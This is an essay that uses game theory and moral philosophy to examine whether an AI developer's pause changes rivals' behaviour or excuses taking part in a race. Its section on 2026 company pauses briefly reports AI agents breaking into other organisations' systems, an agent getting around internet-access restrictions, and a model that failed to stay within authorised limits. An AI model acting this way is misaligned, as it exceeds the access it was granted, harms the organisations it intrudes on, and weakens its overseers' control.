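In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for us and the second is how good it is for the rival, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

We get more by racing whether the rival races (2 rather than 1) or stops (4 rather than 3). The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had stopped. Rodriguez describes the AI industry similarly. Every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first.

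In the assurance game, another name for the stag hunt, each developer likes a joint stop best of all.

| Assurance game | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is that each developer now prefers stopping together to racing alone. Each still prefers to race if the other races, so they could end up either both stopping or both racing. With these numbers, a developer should stop if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop.

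If we stop first and the rival can see that we have, it races in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing gives it 4 instead of 3. In the assurance game it stops, because there stopping gives it 4 instead of 3. Premise 4 is therefore true in the first game and false in the second. Which game we are in depends on the rival's preferences, and the rival may prefer to win even if we sincerely want everyone to stop.

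*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on such games, treats races to build new capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, two states negotiate over autonomous weapons, and each would gain a decisive military advantage by pressing ahead while the other kept to a limit. The distinction between the two kinds of game plausibly applies to AI companies too, since a company gives up much less by copying a rival's safety test than by copying its decision to stop training.

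A company's preferences may also shift from those in the first table to those in the second if it comes to believe its own next system might kill everyone, because it then has less reason to want to win alone. A frightening accident could change several companies' preferences in this way at once.

### When one stop brings five, or none

With more than two developers, each may want to see several others stop before it does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person joins in. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

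Suppose five developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first stops without waiting for anybody. The second needs to see one other developer stop, so it stops next. Two have now stopped, which is enough for the third, and the fourth and fifth follow in the same way.

If the second developer's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first developer still stops, but the other four carry on because each needs to see at least two developers stop, and only one has. The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2.

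In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them end up joining in. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would act.

If each developer has an independent 0.9 chance of causing a catastrophe, the first developer's decision to stop removes the whole risk in the first group but lowers it by only 0.00009 in the second. The four developers still racing in the second group would each stop if enough others did, but someone watching them might conclude that developers ignore one another.

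If the two developers with a threshold of 2 agreed to stop together, each would see two others stopped, and the last two would then follow. Once all five have stopped, none has a reason to start again, because each sees that the other four have stopped. The second group can therefore stay with either one developer stopped or all five, depending on how it got there.

In the group where everybody stops, the second developer to stop matters as much as the first, because if it carries on, so do the three after it. A fifth developer that would never stop doesn't prevent the first four from stopping, but the total risk remains 0.9.

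The model gives all developers equal weight, but a leading company may care far more about its closest rival than about the company in fifth place. It also assumes that thresholds are fixed, though companies may not know their own until they have to decide. The Anthropic employee who commented on the July letter said that companies can't slow down unless everyone does. In a group of five, that is a threshold of 4, and if every company had it, none would slow down first.

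### A race in which the others become more careful

If one developer drops out, the others might become more careful even if none of them stops. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise, and later systems don't affect the outcome.

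A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

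s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With μ and e both at 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 0.8. If one team leaves, the other four raise their safety to 0.25 and the chance falls to 0.75. They do this because each now has a better chance of winning without cutting corners, and so more to lose by cutting them. The whole reduction comes from this response, because the chance of disaster in the model depends only on the safety of the first system built. If the four had kept their safety at 0.2, it would have stayed at 0.8.

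The size of the effect, and even its direction, depend on the conditions.

| What each team knows | μ | e | Risk with five teams | Risk with four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Its own capability | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.0060 |

In the second row, skill matters so much that once a departure leaves four teams, no team has a reason to cut corners and the danger disappears. In the last row, a departure slightly increases the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues consider, though, fewer teams means less risk.

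Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. Secrecy can therefore lower the risk, but they note that it can also prevent the teams from building enough trust to reach an agreement.

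The model has two important limits as a test of premise 4. Its teams all choose at once, so none can stop and then see what the others do. And the benefit of a team leaving disappears if a new team replaces it, because there are then five teams again.

### Two states that can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The paper, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, is by philosophers and policy researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and other institutions, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one.

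Four parameters determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, and is how much worse it is to lose a race that ends safely than to win it.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. A cost of 2 means twice as bad as winning is good.
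- Technological uncertainty represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, more uncertainty makes the winner harder to predict.

Combining these produces four possible outcomes, which the paper calls worlds.

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
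| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. If the harm is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each does best by copying the other, as in the assurance game. So premise 4 is false only in the middle range. Above 8.9, our pause doesn't change the rival's choice, but premise 1 is false because the rival wouldn't have built the system either way.

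A leader far ahead, by contrast, can pause, because with a gap of 0.3 it has a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The laggard races even if the leader pauses when the cost is below about 3.9. Between 3.9 and about 17.8, the leader's restraint stops the laggard, which would race if the leader raced.

It is not extreme to assume that human extinction would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. Governments that made this assumption and accepted the model's 15% risk would pause without waiting for others to do so. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in November 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation, so they evidently see the risk or the stakes differently.

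Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These show that more people are worried, but they are weaker evidence that the people who would decide on a pause now fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing.

A pause is also more attractive in this model than it might be in reality. "Pausing" here means developing superintelligence slowly and perfectly safely, so if both states pause, one of them still wins with a safe system. Even a state that pauses while an equal rival races has an 18% chance of winning. States would have less reason to accept a moratorium if they didn't expect a safe system at the end of it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they model a single decision by two players, and they expect that adding more players would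 shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

### Pausing to see whether others follow

A company that doesn't know which game it is in could stop for a while and find out. Irving proposed this in November 2026, in his reply to Scott Alexander's "Against SURA". His conditional pause works roughly as follows:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable. It may stop only its largest training runs, or small experiments as well.
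2. It defines the pause in its own terms, to fit its existing teams and projects. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it fit what they do.
3. It moves the staff who did this research to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
4. If its pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

These steps limit what the company can lose. It keeps its research team, so rivals can't simply hire them, its existing products still bring in money, and it loses no more time than the trial lasts. Because the company defines the pause itself, it can also start without first negotiating a definition that suits every company.

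The condition can change a rival's choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the numbers in the first table are monthly payoffs and we pause for a two-month trial, a rival that keeps racing gets 4 a month during the trial and 2 a month after we resume. A rival that joins us gets 3 a month for as long as the joint pause lasts. Over three months, racing is worth 10 and joining 9. Over a year, racing is worth 28 and joining 36. The totals are equal at four months, twice the length of the trial, so the rival does better by joining if it expects the contest to last longer than that.

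That calculation assumes nobody can win outright in two months. If the trial is long enough for the rival to build the decisive system, our threat to resume comes too late. The rival also has to believe that we will resume if it doesn't join and won't if it does.

The company that paused then has to decide whether the others have followed. A rival might cancel one large run and keep several smaller ones going, or announce a pause that it had planned for other reasons. Irving does not think companies would necessarily find a conditional pause easier to accept than an unconditional one. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were responding, and in his view companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company could reduce the ambiguity by naming in advance which rivals must stop which kinds of training, and by what date. A rival could still comply with the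 exact terms and do the work in some other way.

People often argue about a pause without specifying which kind they mean. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps proposing a pause in both the United States and China, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. That objection applies to a conditional pause, but only until the trial ends.

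Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends something similar for a whole country. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far too short to provide them.

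If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, even if nobody persuaded them to, because they learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that the United States could slow down by itself and probably keep its lead.

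This estimate concerns something that hasn't happened, but it gives a reason to doubt premise 4 without relying on trust or anyone's preferences. It applies only to a slowdown by the whole American industry, because followers could switch to another leader if only one slowed down.

### What the companies did in 2026

Several companies paused some of their work in 2026. They were all reacting to the same run of accidents, so they weren't necessarily following one another.

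OpenAI acted first, pausing some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July (Kahn, 2026). It was also reacting to what it had learned about Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement on 18 August came only days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

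On 31 August, Anthropic said that it too had paused some training for several weeks. The pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. Anthropic had seemed to reject a slowdown two weeks earlier, so OpenAI's example may have influenced it. But Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave it its own reason to pause. The order of the announcements doesn't show which company would have paused without the other.

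Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such changes of pace a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Fortune, 2026). Rivals can't easily follow an ad hoc pause because they may not hear of it until it is nearly over.

A clearer example of one company following another came in September. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this an excellent commitment by both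 companies, but says that neither has given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

The accidents made outside scrutiny more attractive to both companies, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose the same measure so soon after Anthropic. That timing is good evidence against the strongest form of premise 4, in which rivals pay no attention to one another. It is much weaker evidence that they would follow a rival that stopped development, because a company can accept outside evaluators and still train its next model.

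Later in September, OpenAI paused more of its training after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI was again responding to problems with its own systems.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from 30 November in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks is about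 two fifths of the three and a half months that rivals have typically taken to match OpenAI's record-setting models.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours but did not announce a delay of their own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. As of early December 2026, no other leading company appears to have announced a matching delay, but only a few days have passed, which is too short to tell whether one will.

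| What happened | What came before it | Following or reacting? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in the summer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Reacting |
| Anthropic paused some training environments | Its own break-ins, and OpenAI's pause | Could be either |
| OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic's commitment | Mostly following |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own internal tests | Reacting |
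| Anthropic delayed pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | Neither |

If a rival that had not had an accident of its own now postponed a comparable training run and gave Anthropic's delay as the reason, that would be strong evidence against premise 4. A delay after another serious accident would be much weaker evidence.

Anthropic's delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its security, whatever its rivals do, so it is not a conditional pause in Irving's sense. A competitor can't prolong the delay by joining in, which removes the main incentive that a conditional pause creates. Although smaller experiments continue, the delay resembles a conditional pause in that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and UA.News reports that it is moving more than 100 others. Amodei still rejects a full pause, so a rival has no reason to expect one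 from Anthropic.

Distrust makes following less likely too. Olson (2026) says in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the critical barrier to a pause is that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. If a company suspects that its rival announced a pause to look good before selling shares, it won't count that pause towards its own threshold.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, in The Tribune, raises the question of whether American law might obstruct a slowdown in which the largest companies agree to restrict what they produce. A company that pauses on its own faces less legal risk, because competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors. That gives unilateral and conditional pauses a practical advantage over a private deal. But a company that publicly offers to extend its pause if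 named rivals join could be accused of inviting them to collude. The companies would face the least legal risk if the government set the pace or exempted them from antitrust law.

### The United States gives up biological weapons

Governments faced a similar problem with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He didn't make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. The sacrifice was fairly small, because the United States had nuclear weapons and American officials doubted that biological ones had much military use. They also didn't want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

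Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that demand in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. More than 180 states have since joined.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Yeltsin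 admitted that the programme existed.

American restraint therefore helped change Soviet diplomacy, but it didn't stop the Soviet programme. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had kept a secret programme of their own, so they saw no restraint to follow. The effect on other countries is harder to judge. Iraq also built biological weapons in the 1980s, after signing the convention but before ratifying it. Most countries never tried, though nobody knows how many would have without the American decision and the treaty.

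If Nixon had promised to resume the US biological weapons program unless the Soviet Union also gave up its own, his successors would have had to decide whether it had done so. For years their best evidence would have been cases like the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, whose cause experts debated until the 1990s. This is Irving's problem of ambiguous evidence, and here the ambiguity lasted far longer than any AI company's lead.

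The convention had no system of inspections, and a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine factory. A data centre big enough to train a leading AI model is much harder to hide, but from outside, one that trains new models can look like one that only runs existing ones. To get around this, more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026, according to Nautilus, that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Each country could then worry less about what its rivals did with new chips, though it would still need a way to check the training chips its rivals already had.

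## Whether making no difference excuses taking part

If premises 1 to 4 are all true, a company that stops building a dangerous system changes neither the outcome nor its date. Whether the company may keep building it then depends on premise 5, that an act is not wrong, or not worth forgoing, if it leaves the outcome no better or worse.

Premise 5 follows from act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. People who reject the premise therefore have to show that the act has effects the premise's defenders overlooked, or argue that something other than an act's own effects can make it wrong.

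### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

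A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. The second reason is the argument "better us than them", which depends on the replacement being worse. If the other chemist were no keener than George, George's only excuse for doing the research would be that he makes no difference to it, but his family's income would still be a reason to take the job.

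Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so on their view George is responsible for the other chemist's zealous work as if it were his own. They ask him to set aside a conviction he takes seriously "at the deepest level" because of what somebody else plans to do. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the link between his actions and the convictions he identifies with.

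Consequentialists might try to reach Williams's conclusion by counting side effects, such as George's misery in the job. Williams replies that if taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to regard that misery as irrational and give it little weight. Consequentialists might also say that George would set a bad example. Williams answers in *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his text, that George's situation is not public enough for that. This is true of a junior chemist, but much less true of a leading AI company, whose decision to stop would be widely reported.

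Williams doesn't think integrity outweighs everything. In his second example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should do it. A developer that builds a dangerous system to keep a worse one from arriving first may think the stakes are far higher than Jim's, but the people it puts at risk, unlike the captives, haven't begged it to do so.

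Another limit of the appeal to integrity is that it protects only people who have the conviction in question. A chemist who doesn't mind weapons research can do it without betraying anything he believes in. To criticise him, Williams would have to rely on his broader claim that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

### Glover's weapons scientist

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His example is a scientist who works on chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work if he didn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Most people would not accept the excuse from them, but Glover thinks it is hard to explain why if only consequences matter.

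Glover first separates two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate who is one vote short loses completely, and a vote that doesn't affect who wins doesn't change the result. In a power shortage, someone who leaves a heater on might lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second, which is a real effect but too small to notice. Glover calls the smallest noticeable difference a discrimination threshold.

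For the second kind he proposes the principle of divisibility, under which, if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. If acts with effects too small to notice counted for nothing, the bandits would have done no harm in the second raid.

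Glover's principle applies to AI risks that build up by degrees. If hundreds of companies each hand a few more decisions to AI systems, and people eventually lose control of their institutions, each company has caused part of that loss. But if any one of five systems is enough to kill everyone, the threshold is absolute. The principle then assigns no share of the harm to a developer whose system is redundant, while the Shapley value would assign that developer a fifth.

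Another common reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover agrees with the philosopher David Lyons that this usually adds nothing, because an accurate description of the act must include the fact that somebody equally qualified is waiting to take the job. Leaving out such facts can also lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state that ignored how its enemies would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

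Glover has more hope for side effects:

- The scientist could look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not do with their free time.
- Refusing on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues.
- He could campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he took the job intending to work as slowly as possible, he would have to deceive his employer every day, and the habit could spread to the rest of his life.

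Joseph Rotblat's career illustrates the third of these. After leaving Los Alamos, he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Side effects can also favour taking the job. Glover accepts that a consequentialist might tell a scientist to take it if the scientist had little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work.

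Some people would say he should refuse anyway. Glover names their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that when refusing makes the outcome worse, somebody else probably suffers so that the person refusing can keep clean hands. He also thinks the principle depends on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and deliberately allowing it. In reply to Williams, he adds that people can discount a moral feeling without losing their integrity. For example, somebody revolted by animal experiments may decide, after considering their medical benefits, that the reaction was exaggerated.

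Glover thinks people find the principle attractive partly because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. He would see an admirable trait in Jim if Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot. He would think much less of Jim if Jim explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was preserving his integrity rather than saving nineteen lives. Similarly, one can admire an engineer for resigning from an AI company and still think the resignation did no good, or did harm.

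### Two shooters and one victim

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. If we judge each act only by its own separate effects, neither shooter did anything wrong.

Parfit rejects that conclusion in his chapter *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. He argues that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The shooters together killed the man, since he would have lived if both had acted differently. Five developers who each release a lethal system on the same morning act wrongly for the same reason, even though none could have prevented the catastrophe alone.

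The principle needs a limit on which groups count. Suppose a woman across the street was eating an apple when the two shooters fired. If all three had acted differently, the man would have lived, so she also belongs to a group that could have saved him. Parfit avoids blaming her by counting only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here is the two shooters.

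But counting only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm can leave out too many people. In the earlier example, two rival developers both need chips from a sole supplier, and the supplier and either developer are together enough to cause a catastrophe. If all three go ahead, the supplier could have prevented the catastrophe alone, so the smallest group contains only the supplier. Both developers are then excused, although they could have prevented it by stopping together. A better test counts any group that could have prevented the harm and needed every member to do so. The two developers count, because neither could have prevented the catastrophe without the other, while the woman with the apple is still excluded.

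This version also works when there are more developers than the catastrophe requires. If any three of five are enough to cause it and all five go ahead, any three could have prevented it by holding back. Each developer belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three, so none can claim that its participation was surplus.

The case is harder when one shooter knows that the other is certain to fire. Under Parfit's principle, his shot is still wrong, and most people would agree if he fired out of malice. But suppose someone will release another prisoner if he fires. If he refuses, the victim still dies and the other prisoner is not released. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues that there is no point in trying to "cooperate" with people who are sure to cause the harm anyway, and that those people are at fault.

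The same post explains that making no difference becomes a problem for a moral theory if everybody follows the theory successfully and they still bring about a terrible result together. If four developers are reckless and would never stop, the fifth can blame them. But if each of the five would stop if the others did, and each goes ahead because it expects the others to go ahead, they all satisfy premise 5 and cause the catastrophe together. They would all have held back if they had accepted Parfit's principle. A developer that relies on premise 5 therefore needs to know whether its rivals are reckless or are reasoning the same way it is.

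The principle may not apply to someone who takes part to reduce harm. If George's presence slows the research, and nothing he does advances it, the set of acts that causes the harm would have done more damage without him. But if a researcher makes a model both safer and more capable, the capability work may belong to that set.

The principle has only weak support for anyone who doesn't already share Parfit's reaction to the shooters. Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation* that Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about acts that overdetermine harm, and those are the cases in dispute.

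### A small chance of a very large harm

A consequentialist's simplest reply is that hardly anybody knows they will make no difference. Shelly Kagan developed this reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), his response to Parfit's chapter. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Most customers have no effect on the order, but each has a one-in-25 chance of triggering it. As *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains, the small chance and the large effect balance out, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.

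Holding back is worthwhile when p × H is greater than the loss from holding back, where p is the chance that holding back prevents the harm and H is the size of the harm. An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so holding back can be worthwhile even when p is extremely small. The results below use the three earlier five-developer examples and assume that nobody replaces the developer that withdraws.

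| Risk from the five developers | Chance that one withdrawal prevents extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 each, independent | 0.0096 | 77 million |
| 0.9 each, independent | 0.00009 | 720,000 |
| 0.3, with all five failing together or not at all | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a company's withdrawal is almost certain to achieve nothing, but it still saves about 700,000 lives in expectation. Suppose an engineer's resignation has a one-in-a-million chance of making the company withdraw. Resigning would then save an expected 77 lives in the first row and about 0.7 in the second. In the third row, Kagan's reply gives neither the company nor the engineer a reason to stop.

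Kagan's reply does not dispute premise 5, and it can also support taking part. Anyone who uses it has to weigh the chance that resigning prevents a catastrophe against the chance that it causes one. If the engineer's resignation has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, but a two-in-a-million chance of causing one because nobody else would have caught a particular mistake, she should stay.

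In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2018), Mark Budolfson rejects the reply. He objects that people may know enough about buffers in a supply chain to be confident that they are far from any threshold, an objection that *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses. Suppose a farm will cut production only if weekly sales fall below 9,000 chickens, and sales always lie between 9,900 and 10,100. A single customer who stops buying then has virtually no chance of triggering a cut. The average effect of a purchase (the farm's output divided by its sales) is still one chicken, but that average doesn't measure the effect of one more or one fewer purchase.

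Budolfson's objection is a good one when somebody knows where the threshold is. A developer with four rivals, each certain to go ahead and cause a catastrophe, knows that its own restraint would prevent nothing unless all four rivals also stopped. In practice, a company knows much less about its rivals than a farm knows about its sales. In Granovetter's model, raising one person's threshold by one can decide whether a single actor stops or all of them do, and no company can look up its rivals' thresholds. The objection is therefore stronger against a junior engineer at a company with thousands of staff than against a leading developer. But it does show that a large possible harm isn't enough reason to refrain unless people also have some reason to think they might be near the threshold.

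### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky raises a different objection to Kagan. She argues that some collective harms may have no threshold. In a version of one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each turn up the current through a single victim by one step. The victim can't feel the difference any one step makes, but after a thousand he is in agony. Kagan's argument requires that some steps make the pain worse. Nefsky replies that there may be no such steps, because the line between one level of pain and the next is vague.

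*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's approach against Nefsky's objection. According to the same blog's earlier post on Kagan, such cases are always misdescribed. Either many of the steps each make the pain slightly worse, or a few make it much worse, and the expected effect of a step is much the same either way. This seems right about pain, since a thousand steps that each added nothing could hardly add up to agony. Nefsky's objection also matters less for extinction, because there is a clear difference between some people surviving and nobody surviving. It is more relevant to a gradual loss of control, where no particular product or decision may mark the point at which people lost it.

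Many people vote without thinking one vote could decide the election, but still believe they are helping their candidate. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky argues that they are "getting something importantly right". On her account, an act can help bring about an outcome if the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people acted that way. The act is not superfluous, even if the outcome would never depend on it alone.

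The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is an example. No government would have responded differently to 1,133 signatures than to 1,134, but the letter could have failed if too few people had signed it, so each signer helped. An engineer who resigns may help in the same way if the company would change course after losing enough staff, even if no single resignation would change the outcome.

A less welcome result of Nefsky's account is that it gives no reason to stop to a developer who knows that four others are certain to cause a catastrophe, even though Parfit's principle implies that this fifth developer acts wrongly. Holding back can't help to prevent the catastrophe, because an act can't help to bring about something that is sure not to happen. The fifth release doesn't help to cause the catastrophe either, because there is no chance that it will fail to happen for lack of releases. By contrast,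 a safety researcher who takes part to reduce harm can help to prevent a catastrophe without being indispensable, as long as there is a real chance that it will happen because too few people did such work.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky has found a reason to act. He argues that her account gives the wrong results in some cases, which may mean that nobody ever has a reason to help in her sense. He adds that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies. The engineer, for example, can accept that her resignation would help in Nefsky's sense and still ask why she should give up her job if the company will do the same thing either way.

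### Blame when a backup was waiting

Both of Parfit's shooters fire, but the other chemist in George's story never makes a weapon if George takes the job. That chemist is a backup cause, so there is no second act to group with George's. An argument by Harry Frankfurt about moral responsibility fits this case more closely.

Many people accept the principle of alternative possibilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) puts it, a person is responsible for what she has done "only if she could have done otherwise". Frankfurt attacked this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) with a counterexample about two men, Black and Jones, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make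 him do it, but would rather not reveal this. He waits, and will intervene only if Jones is about to choose something else. For his own reasons, Jones decides to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Black played no part in what happened, so his presence does not seem to excuse Jones. Some philosophers answer that Jones did have an alternative. As Uzquiano explains in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Jones could at least have shown the first sign of deciding differently, which would have prompted Black to act. Philosophers call this a "flicker of freedom".

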